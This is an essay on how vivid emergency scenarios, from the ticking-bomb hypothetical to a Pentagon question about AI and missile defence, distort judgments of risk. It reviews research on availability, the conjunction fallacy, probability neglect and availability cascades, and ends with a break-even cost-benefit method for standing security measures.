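# How vivid emergency scenarios shape public debate over deploying powerful AI

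## What an emergency scenario does in a policy argument

An emergency scenario is a concrete story, real or imagined, of an urgent and terrible event, told to support or oppose a policy. People have used such stories to argue about torture, wiretapping, encryption, gun control and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. One came up in early December 2025, in a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's ban on using its technology with autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward American soil and its models could stop them.

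The two sides disagree about what Amodei replied, but anyone who tries to answer the question faces the same dilemma. Answering yes means letting the missiles land, while answering no means admitting that the restriction should sometimes give way. By the following February, the Pentagon wanted it to give way in all circumstances, and was demanding terms that covered "all lawful uses" of the models, whether or not the country was under attack.

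Claude is a frontier AI model, a term the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) uses for the most advanced foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that other software can run on. California's law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. No single body decides how people may use such a model. The developer writes a usage policy, large customers such as the Pentagon negotiate the terms, and the government can intervene directly. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and lifted the order eighteen days later.

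### Three kinds of scenario

Some emergency scenarios are real events retold. *The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009) lists many American statutes named after victims. Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities, is named after a murdered girl, and the Brady Law on gun control is named after the press secretary who was disabled for life by a bullet meant for President Reagan. Nobody can call these stories far-fetched, because they happened, but a listener can ask whether they are typical. Gun control, as Schauer and Zeckhauser point out, mostly concerns professional criminals and domestic violence, which an attempt on a president's life does not resemble.

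A pure hypothetical comes with no claim that the event has ever happened. The best known is the ticking-bomb case, a thought experiment in which breaking a moral rule is the only way to stop an imminent attack. *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”* (Scheppele, 2005) traces it through four decades. In 1961 the American lawyer Charles Black imagined an atom bomb ticking in a city while the man who knew its location sat silent in a police station. An Argentine general, defending the torture of the regime's opponents in the "dirty war", put the bomb in an apartment building with two hundred residents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American writers moved it to Manhattan, an elementary school and a shopping mall, and the judge Richard Posner replaced it with a suitcase of smallpox. The teller can adjust the details until refusing to torture feels absurd, and nearly everyone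 who tells the story ends up defending torture in some cases, with Black the only exception Scheppele knew of.

The remaining kind is a forecast written as a story, with dates, actors and a chain of causes. The writer claims that these events will happen, or well might, unless policy changes. Many warnings about AI take this form, describing a system that escapes its developers' control over some months, or a small group that makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Unlike a pure hypothetical, a forecast is a claim about probability, so later events can count against it.

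In practice, speakers often shift between using an emergency scenario to test a principle and using it to describe a real threat. Thaler (2018), in *Unhinged Frames*, divides defenders of the ticking-bomb case into two groups. "Realists" such as the law professor Alan Dershowitz hold that the situation is very rare but does recur, and they use it to attack the legal ban on torture. "Clarificationists" such as the philosopher Fritz Allhoff use it only to test a principle and claim nothing about how often it arises. Problems arise when a listener accepts the case as a test of principle and the speaker then uses it to describe the threat.

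### The steps of the argument

The argument begins with a terrible event. In Scheppele's version, a terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off within hours, and you have caught him. You can torture him, or keep your principles and let millions die. "Put that way, the decision seems easy," she writes.

Next, the speaker treats the event as likely, usually without giving a figure. The speaker assumes both that such emergencies happen often enough to deserve a policy and that the people involved would recognise one. In the ticking-bomb story, you know that there is a bomb and that it will explode, whereas a real interrogator would have to wonder whether there was a bomb at all.

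The speaker then assumes that the proposed tool works and that nothing else would. In the ticking-bomb case, the prisoner has the information, may be the only person who has it, and tells the truth under torture. Scheppele doubts each of these assumptions about real interrogations. Michael's question to Amodei has the same structure, since its "if" clause includes the claim that the models could stop the missiles. Anyone who answers the question as posed cannot ask whether Claude could help against a hypersonic missile, or whether existing defences would do as well without it.

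The last step is to demand a standing rule, which covers everyone for as long as it is in force, on the basis of a story about one person's decision on one day. Scheppele describes how the listener gets there. If you would torture in this case, you cannot say you would never torture, so all that is left to discuss is how many lives justify it. The hypothetical, in her words, "has wedged us" into that position. But the listener answered as a lone individual, while a government acts through institutions. The philosopher Henry Shue, whose argument the Prindle Institute (2022) summarises, made the same point on practical grounds, arguing that untrained torturers are unlikely to get good information, so a state that wants torture to work on the day of the bomb has to train and supervise professional torturers all year round.

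An emergency scenario can refute a ban without exceptions, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. But it is no basis for choosing among the remaining positions, which range from "almost never" to "whenever officials see fit". Americans seem to have recognized this limit in January 2005, when 59% of respondents to a poll that Scheppele cites said they would not approve of their government torturing known terrorists, even ones who knew details of future attacks.

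Emergency scenarios have long been part of technology policy debates. Gelman (2006), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, recalls that during the American debate over government access to encryption keys, officials kept asking what would happen if investigators could not save a kidnapped girl because they could not read emails that they knew contained her location. The question included every step of the argument, even the investigators' certainty about what the emails said. Privacy advocates had no good reply, since they could hardly answer "let the kid die", although the proposal was about access to keys in general and the girl was one imagined case.

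The same steps can support either using a technology or holding it back. Someone could imagine a person building a plague with the help of an AI model, treat that as likely, and assume that withholding the model would prevent it and that no other safeguard (such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, or blocking only the dangerous biology questions) would. They could then demand that nobody have the model for any purpose. This argument has the same gaps as the missile question. Schauer and Zeckhauser describe a real case in which companies retreated under pressure from sympathetic stories. The manufacturers of breast implants "essentially gave up" and set up a $4.25 billion compensation fund, even though the best scientific studies showed no evidence of harm. The lawsuits that people remembered had the most sympathetic plaintiffs.

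### Why the form is not a fallacy

Even so, arguing from an emergency is not necessarily a mistake. Bombs do go off, children do disappear, and a rule that nobody has tested against a hard case may fail when one arises. Jeff McMahan makes the best case I know of for using this method in philosophy.

In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, McMahan argues that a historical case brings associations and stray details that sway people's judgment, while an invented one lets them consider a single factor by itself. He answers the objection that nobody could be certain of the facts in a real ticking-bomb case by arguing that the same is true of every act of self-defence, since the apparent attacker might be harmless. The uncertainty is much greater with torture, but McMahan considers this a difference of degree.

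McMahan also thinks the huge death toll in the usual story misleads people about their own reasons for accepting torture. In his variant, the captured terrorist has ordered his men to torture one innocent person somewhere, and torturing the terrorist is the way to find out where. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible, because the terrorist is to blame for the fact that somebody must suffer. If so, the justification never depended on the millions of lives in the Manhattan version. Shrinking the catastrophe is a useful check on any emergency scenario, because it shows which conclusions depend only on the number of victims.

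McMahan does not want torture legalised. Thaler reports that he separates whether an act is morally permissible from whether the law should authorise it. So a person can accept that torture is permissible in an emergency and still oppose a law authorising it. *The ticking bomb problem* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, shows what this might look like in law. It proposes enforcing the ban in every case, but letting a court treat a proven emergency and an immediate confession as mitigation. Even then, it argues, the torturer should lose their job and spend some time in prison.

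Some critics would not accept even this much of the method. Luban (2008) argues in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* that a society needs some acts to remain unthinkable, and that the ticking-bomb case wears down that boundary by turning a moral choice into a stylised puzzle. This is a serious worry about torture, but it is harder to apply to missile defence or camera surveillance, where the disputed acts are ordinary parts of government and the argument is over their limits.

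Schauer and Zeckhauser are suspicious of vivid cases, but they allow that a rule stricter than the average case warrants is sometimes the only effective way to control a rare event with grave consequences. This matters for AI, where people who warn of disaster often say that even one would be too many. They may be right, but showing it takes evidence about the likelihood of disaster, the alternatives and the drawbacks of a strict rule, which a vivid scenario doesn't provide.

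### Five questions to put to any emergency scenario

A listener can ask about each gap in the argument. The same questions apply whether the speaker is an official who wants a new search power, a campaigner who wants to abolish it, a researcher who warns of an AI catastrophe or a sceptic who warns that caution will delay cures.

1. How likely is the emergency? The answer should be a rate over a stated period, for the event as the speaker describes it. For a search or a screening programme it also requires the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is in the whole population that officials are searching.

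2. Would the measure change the outcome, compared with the next best option? The harm it prevents beyond what that option would have prevented is its counterfactual benefit. When the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone after the San Bernardino terrorist attack, Apple never gave in, and the FBI got into the phone anyway through existing bugs, as Albergotti recalls.

3. What does the measure cost the rest of the time? Schauer and Zeckhauser take the example of a ban on phone calls while driving. A sensible legislator would want to know how many drivers make calls, how many accidents result, and what a ban would change and at what price. One dreadful crash answers none of that. Likelihood, counterfactual benefit and everyday cost can then go into a single rough comparison.

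4. Could a narrow exception cover it? An emergency exception is a clause that lifts a prohibition only in defined urgent situations, and where one is workable the case for scrapping the whole prohibition is much weaker. Exceptions have their own danger, which is that officials stretch them. The UN Convention Against Torture rules them out for that practice with the words "No exceptional circumstances whatsoever".

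5. What did the record later show? Scheppele asked whether American interrogators after 2001 were using coercion in situations like the one in the hypothetical, and concluded, on information up to March 2005, that actual practice did not match it in the details that mattered. Records have limits, though. An attack that somebody quietly prevented may leave little public trace, and a disaster that has not happened yet may still happen, so for some forecasts about AI there is as yet no record to consult.

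## How vivid examples change judgments of risk

The first of the five questions, about the likelihood of the emergency, is the one listeners most often have to answer without figures. Few people know how many terrorist plots the police uncover in a year, and there are no cases to count for an event that has never happened. People still estimate the likelihood. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make these estimates, and some of the most quoted findings have held up much better than others.

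### Examples that come easily to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works well, because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

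The two psychologists asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 people chose first for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that first was twice as common. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

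They also played people recorded lists of 39 names. In each list, 19 were famous people of one sex and 20 were less famous people of the other. When 99 listeners were asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex of the famous people. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others. Fame made names easier to recall, much as a week of headlines does for a crime.

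One-off events, such as a missile attack next year, can't be counted the way names and letters can. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people construct a story leading from the present to such an event and treat the ease of constructing it as a clue to the event's likelihood. A speaker who supplies a finished story spares them the work of constructing one. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) gives the example of someone assessing a risky expedition by imagining what could go wrong. If they vividly imagine many mishaps, the expedition will look extremely dangerous, whatever the actual odds, while dangers that nobody thinks of will be left out of the assessment.

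In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, to compare 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and choose which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about twenty times as many. Another 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. Their estimates for homicide and stroke were almost equal, though stroke killed eleven times as many people.

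The researchers then read the local newspaper's issues from every other month of 1975. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times the space. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. People who were told about these biases and instructed to avoid them did not give better answers.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the lesson that textbooks have drawn from this work, that newspapers exaggerate dramatic deaths and readers believe them. The search found 816 articles, but only two reported both people's estimates and media coverage for the same causes of death, one with 45 people in Germany and the other with 85 in Switzerland. The media over-represented dramatic deaths in Germany, Switzerland and the United States, but the public overestimated them only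 in the original American data. When the three datasets were pooled, the results were five to seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates than if it did. The best predictor of those estimates was how many deaths of each kind people could recall among their own family and acquaintances.

People seem able to discount what they see on the news when asked for a count. That is reassuring about ordinary risks, though three small datasets can't settle the matter, and Pachur allows that coverage may still affect how much people worry. It is less reassuring about emergency scenarios, because hardly anybody has a relative who died in a missile strike or an engineered plague. Without the personal experience that corrects the news in these studies, people have mostly stories to go on.

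Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than the others did. Among 93 other students asked about a college football team, those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major bowl game, but their forecasts of the team's overall record did not change. Asking some students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference to their predictions, so imagining it was apparently enough.

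A risk can seem less likely when people find it hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented disease. Some read that it caused everyday symptoms such as headaches and aching muscles, and others that it caused symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read the description, those who imagined catching the everyday version thought they were more likely to get it, while those who struggled to imagine the obscure version thought they were less likely to. Advocates who worry about a diffuse danger therefore have a reason to find a single scene that illustrates it, and a serious danger with no such scene may get too little attention.

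### Why detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

A good scenario has dates, places and causes. Each detail makes it more persuasive but less probable, since more things have to happen for the story to come true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. They asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that year that would cause such a flood. The earthquake story cannot be more probable, because every such flood in California is also a flood in North America, but its average estimate was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for the flood alone.

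Professional forecasters have also made the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. At a congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983, and asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean "a suspension without an invasion".

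The answers people gave in these experiments can be partly defended. Someone who had never thought of a Californian earthquake causing a flood learns from the question that there is one more way for a great flood to happen, and should then raise their estimate for floods in general. Forecasters write detailed scenarios partly because they can be informative in this way. The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked a question of this kind about a number of people out of a hundred instead of a percentage, the share of respondents who made the error fell from about two-thirds to about a quarter. Some psychologists attribute part of the remaining error to how people understand words such as "and" and "probable". Even so, a detailed forecast is no more likely than any one of its steps. If a forecast has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones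 before, the whole forecast has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step plausible will probably guess higher.

Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther found something similar when they asked people to put a price on fear. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), they asked what people would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. The average offer was $12.03 for a policy that paid out on death from any cause, and $14.12 for one that paid out only on death from terrorism. One line of arithmetic shows why this cannot be right:

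chance of dying from any cause = chance of dying from terrorism + chance of dying from anything else

The left side can never be smaller than the first term on the right, so the wider policy is always worth at least as much. People in the study also valued cover against mechanical failure alone, at $10.31. People would thus have paid $24.43 for two policies that together covered less than the one they valued at $12.03. The sample was small and no money changed hands, so the exact amounts mean little. But the ordering fits with the flood forecasts, since "terrorism" brings a picture to mind and "any cause" does not.

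### Ignoring the odds

In the studies described so far, people misjudged the probability. They may also know the probability but give it little weight because the outcome is so bad. This is called probability neglect. A reliable figure can correct a wrong estimate, but it does little to counter probability neglect.

In the standard experiment, from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, which is roughly what the odds justify. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock instead, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, an increase of less than half for a danger 99 times as likely.

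*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) offers an explanation. It distinguishes the emotions people expect to have after an outcome, such as regret, from the fear or dread they feel while deciding. Earlier theories of choice dealt mainly with expected emotions. The dread people feel while deciding depends on how they picture the outcome, and they picture an electric shock in much the same way whether its probability is 1% or 99%.

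This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Rottenstreich and Hsee reported a companion experiment in which people preferred $50 to a kiss from a favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that reran 28 well-known psychology experiments with thousands of participants, failed to reproduce that result, but it did not test the shock experiment. The people in the shock study may also have been acting sensibly, because someone with a 1% chance of a shock still has to wait for it, and avoiding that dread may be worth a few dollars.

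Sunstein applied the idea to public policy in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003). His main example was the two snipers who killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. About five million people lived in the area, so even with one killing every three days, each resident faced a daily risk of about one in fifteen million, far below many risks they routinely took. But they stayed indoors, and schools cancelled outdoor events. Sunstein argued that governments face strong demand for action when an outcome is frightening, whatever its odds, and that some of the resulting laws will cost more than the danger justifies. He also accepted that widespread fear is itself a harm, which a government can reasonably spend money to reduce. A measure that does little to reduce the danger might therefore still be worth having if it calms people, though it would be hard to defend honestly in the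 terms politicians usually use.

### From judgment to behaviour

The best-known estimate of deaths caused by such fear concerns driving after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many Americans stopped flying, and some drove instead, which is much more dangerous for a long journey. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the pattern of earlier years. He found about 350 more than expected, which is more than the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In a follow-up two years later, he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over twelve months.

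Other researchers have disputed both the number of extra road deaths after 9/11 and their cause. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, Su and colleagues (2009) found no nationwide increase in traffic beyond its usual growth. They did find more fatal crashes and more drink- and drug-driving offences in the Northeast, near the attacks, which they attributed to stress. In *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon adjusted for weather, road conditions and existing trends and estimated more deaths than Gigerenzer had, with 327 extra a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. In 2012, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared states and found that the extra driving depended much more on how many highways and cars a state had than on how near it was to New York, which fits better with people replacing flights than with stress.

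Some hundreds of people, and possibly a few thousand, probably died because fear of hijackings led them to drive instead of fly. None of these studies observed individuals choosing between a car and a plane, and some travellers may have been avoiding longer airport queues rather than hijackers. The reaction also isn't universal, since López-Rousseau found that people in Spain took fewer trains after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 but did not drive more. Still, the American case shows how easily the harm caused by a precaution can go unnoticed, because these deaths happened one at a time on ordinary roads.

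Fiction can have some of the same influence. In *If Torture Is Wrong, What About 24?* (2018), Kearns and Young showed people clips from the television thriller *24*, in which the hero regularly tortures suspects to stop an attack. Some clips showed torture working and others showed it failing. Viewers who saw it work expressed more support for torture afterwards than before. Television writers can make torture work, though Scheppele doubted that real interrogations go this way. However, the experiment measured opinions soon after the clip, and the change may not last until the next election.

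### How much does vividness itself do?

Most of the laboratory experiments reviewed in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) found that making information vivid had little or no effect on what people concluded. Psychologists had believed for years that vivid information was more persuasive. Most of the experiments compared a colourful and a plain version of the same message, or the message with and without pictures. Case histories were an exception, since a single story about one person often outweighed statistics about many. Taylor and Thompson also thought that a vivid item might have an advantage when it competes with duller ones for attention, as it does in the news but not in most experiments.

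People may overestimate how much vivid messages persuade others. Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988), in *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?*, found that colourful messages did not change readers' own opinions much more than plain ones did, but that readers expected them to be more persuasive to other people. Critics of emergency scenarios could be making the same mistake about the public.

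Allen and Preiss (1997) pooled earlier experiments and found statistical evidence slightly more persuasive than narrative. Which is more persuasive seems to depend on how threatened people feel. Freling and colleagues (2014) found evidence that people favor anecdotes over data when a threat looks like a real possibility for them. They gave the example of choosing between two preventive medicines, one with good trial data behind it and one with good anecdotes. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 61 studies, Freling and a larger group found that statistics were more influential overall, but that anecdotes were more influential when the issue involved a severe threat, concerned health, or was personal. Emergency scenarios usually meet at least one of those conditions.

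The identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to do more for one named person than for many anonymous ones, has fared worst of these findings. People often illustrate it with Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987 and received more than $700,000 in donations. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, noted that donors in such cases might be responding to the victim's face and history, so they varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In one experiment, some participants lost money and others could give them some back. People gave more when the loser had already been drawn, although they learned nothing about that person.

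*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports a widely cited experiment on charitable giving. Participants who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave Save the Children an average of $2.38 out of $5. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to reduce sympathy for Rokia.

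*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the *Sympathy and callousness* study with about a thousand people and found no effect of identifying the victim. Identification explained 0.000 of the variation in donations, with a 95% interval that ends at 0.003, according to FORRT's entry on the original study in a public register of replications. The repeat used hypothetical donations and the original used real ones, which might account for some of the gap. But a pre-registered rerun of Kogut and Ritov's classic experiment, with 1,835 Americans, also found no effect of identification. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) had found only a weak correlation of 0.05, which shrank to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

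Present evidence doesn't show that laws named after murdered children exist because people naturally care more about one named victim, and there are other explanations. Thousands of victims go unnoticed for every one who gets a statute, and campaigners and reporters choose the few with the most affecting stories. One case can then reach millions of people. If a small fraction of them write to a legislator, that can be enough to get a law passed, even if the average person is no more moved by the story than by a table of statistics.

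### How one person's fear becomes a public demand

Laboratory studies test people one at a time, but people form their opinions about risk among other people. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, described how a belief can reinforce itself in this setting through an availability cascade. People repeat a claim in public, and the repetition makes it easier to recall and therefore more plausible to others, who repeat it too.

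Some people repeat a claim partly because they know little about the subject and take other people's belief as evidence, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. This can be rational. Suppose that a waste site is either dangerous or safe, with even odds, and that each resident has a private hint that is right two times out of three. Residents speak in turn. If the first two both say "dangerous", the odds of danger are 4 to 1. A third resident whose own hint points to "safe" will cut those odds to 2 to 1 and still say "dangerous". Everyone afterwards will say the same, whatever their own hint, so their statements add no evidence to the first two. If the site is in fact safe, the first two hints will both be wrong one time in nine.

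Others go along with the prevailing view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein call this a reputational cascade, and it removes dissenters from the debate when their information would be most useful. They use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who understand these dynamics and can exploit them. Such people work on every side. Companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards, and environmental groups publicise Chernobyl.

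Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt, and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. A school and about two hundred houses were built there. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began running stories about burnt children and black sludge. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency confirmed this in early 1978 and reported that the levels were not threatening.

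Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, read the newspaper stories and went from door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association, urged residents to report every symptom to their doctors, even a couple of extra pimples, and took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to stay in the news. The local health department handed out figures that showed no excess of leukaemia but did not explain them, so the residents could not interpret them. The state's health commissioner called the site a "time bomb" in a published report, and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense. Anyone who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

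In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome damage in eleven of 36 Love Canal residents. Somebody had leaked the study before peer review, and scientists later discredited it. Residents took two federal officials hostage the same month, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which called for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone, and they cite an agency study that found no contamination in 6,000 samples from the area and beyond.

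Their account is open to challenge. It draws mainly on Gibbs's own memoir and on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who was sceptical of many environmental scares. Vianna and Polan, writing in *Science* in 1984, found an excess of underweight babies among families who had lived along the site's old drainage channels during the years of dumping. The agency was also drafting a law on hazardous dumps before the publicity began, so Love Canal may have drawn attention to a real problem even if the site was harmless. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by rousing an indifferent public.

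Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, set off a quicker scare. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported warnings from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that residues could give children cancer. Parents stopped buying apples, schools stopped serving them, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops within months. Kuran and Sunstein count this as a costly error about a minor risk. But the Environmental Protection Agency continued to class a breakdown product of Alar as a probable human carcinogen, so the dispute is mostly about how large the risk was and whether it justified the panic.

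Kuran and Sunstein admit in a footnote that they use a few memorable cases to persuade readers of the power of memorable cases. This is a weakness because they picked three scares they considered mistaken. The cases therefore cannot show how often cascades go wrong, or how often a real danger goes unaddressed because nobody started one. The theory is also easy to use against any fear one does not share, even though a belief that spread by repetition may still be true. Writers have since applied it to American alarm about missing children, and the investor Marc Andreessen has applied it to fear of AI.

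"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" proposes safeguards that would slow the government down without silencing anybody. These include peer review of the science behind regulations, cost-benefit analysis, a body in Congress to compare risks, and more protection for civil servants from sudden public pressure. The paper also proposes a government website where people could look up the size of a risk. Peer review might well have stopped the chromosome study, but the paper's own example suggests the website would help less. In 1980 the governor of New York appointed an expert panel on Love Canal, which endorsed none of the reports of serious harm and had almost no influence on what followed.

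### Fears that express values

All of these remedies give experts more say over which fears count as errors, and critics have objected to that on democratic grounds. Surveys in the late 1970s found that experts judged nuclear power much less risky than students and League of Women Voters members did, and judged surgery and X-rays more risky. Yet the same laypeople estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than almost any other hazard they were asked about. They worried about an unusually deadly year, and about a danger that strangers had imposed on them.

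In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that people's views about which risks matter express their views about how society should work, including who deserves trust and how much freedom business or government should have. They argued that treating those views as errors and handing the decision to experts removes the values along with the errors. Sunstein replied that most people who fear something believe it is dangerous as a matter of fact, and would want to know if they were wrong. He had already partly conceded this point in *Precautions against What* (2005), where he wrote that people's predispositions, including cultural ones, sometimes shape what comes to mind, so two groups can watch the same news and remember different dangers. He also pointed out that every precaution creates hazards of its own, so a society cannot avoid choosing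 which risks to notice.

The experiments help to separate preferences from mistakes. Someone who would rather prevent one disaster that kills a thousand people than a thousand separate deaths is expressing a preference, which a democracy has to take into account. But offering more for insurance against terrorism than for insurance against everything, including terrorism, is a mistake, and people who make it would probably agree if they saw the two policies side by side.

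## When a worst case is a good reason to act

The insurance buyers could at least compare prices. The public usually hears a story in support of a proposal to search every bag or tap every phone, but no estimate of its downsides. The first three of the five questions cover the missing quantities, and a short formula combines the answers.

### The decision rule

A standing measure is one that stays in force all year, whether or not anything is happening. It pays if

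p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the emergency arises in a given year, and L is the loss if it ends badly, in money, lives or any other unit that can also measure C. C is the yearly cost of the measure, including wages, equipment, the time of innocent people, harm from mistakes, and officials' unapproved uses of the measure.

The remaining symbol, d, is the easiest to get wrong. It is the counterfactual reduction in the chance of harm, meaning the chance that the emergency ends badly under the next best option minus the chance with the measure in place. If ordinary police work would stop six plots in ten, and a new power would raise that to seven, then d is 0.1. Officials who announce that the new power "helped stop seven plots in ten" are including the six that police would have stopped anyway. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use the same four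 quantities and call the method a back-of-the-envelope approach.

Someone who tells a vivid emergency scenario describes only the loss (L), and implicitly assumes that it is certain to happen (p = 1) and that the proposed measure would fully prevent it (d = 1). The measure's cost (C) hardly comes up, because the story covers only one day of the years the measure would be in place.

Suppose a city is considering bag searches at all its railway stations. In this invented example, a bomb on a crowded platform would cost $1 billion in deaths, injuries and damage. The searches would cost $40 million a year, made up of $25 million for guards and scanners, $12 million for passengers' lost time, and $3 million for wrongful detentions and abuse. That looks cheap compared with a $1 billion loss.

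Now suppose such a bombing would happen about once in fifty years, so p is 0.02. Suppose also that d is 0.25, because the police already catch some bombers and others would see the guards and attack a market instead. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.25 × $1 billion, or $5 million a year, which is an eighth of the cost. The storyteller exaggerated the benefit 200-fold by leaving p and d at 1.

### Running the sum backwards

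Nobody knows p, but break-even analysis shows how high it would have to be for a measure to justify its cost. For the railway searches, that is $40 million ÷ (0.25 × $1 billion), or 0.16, which is about one bombing every six years. A council that cannot say whether the true rate is one in thirty years or one in a hundred can still be fairly sure that it is lower than one in six. The same method works for d. If p is 0.02, d would have to be 2 for the searches to break even. Since d cannot exceed 1, even perfect searches would cost more than they save.

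Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied this test to American domestic security as a whole. They estimated that by 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more on it than before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asked how often terrorists would have to succeed without the extra spending for it to be justified. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by half, and that the extra spending had cut it by a further 45 percentage points. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second deliberately favors the spending.

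| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small attack, such as the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper limit for the London bombings of July 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $1 trillion | A nuclear bomb in a port | One in 6 years |
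| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | One in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart sometimes write as if the spending would have to stop all 1,667 of the small attacks. That overstates their own result, because stopping 45% of them, or 750, would recover the $75 billion at $100 million each. That is still about two attacks a day.

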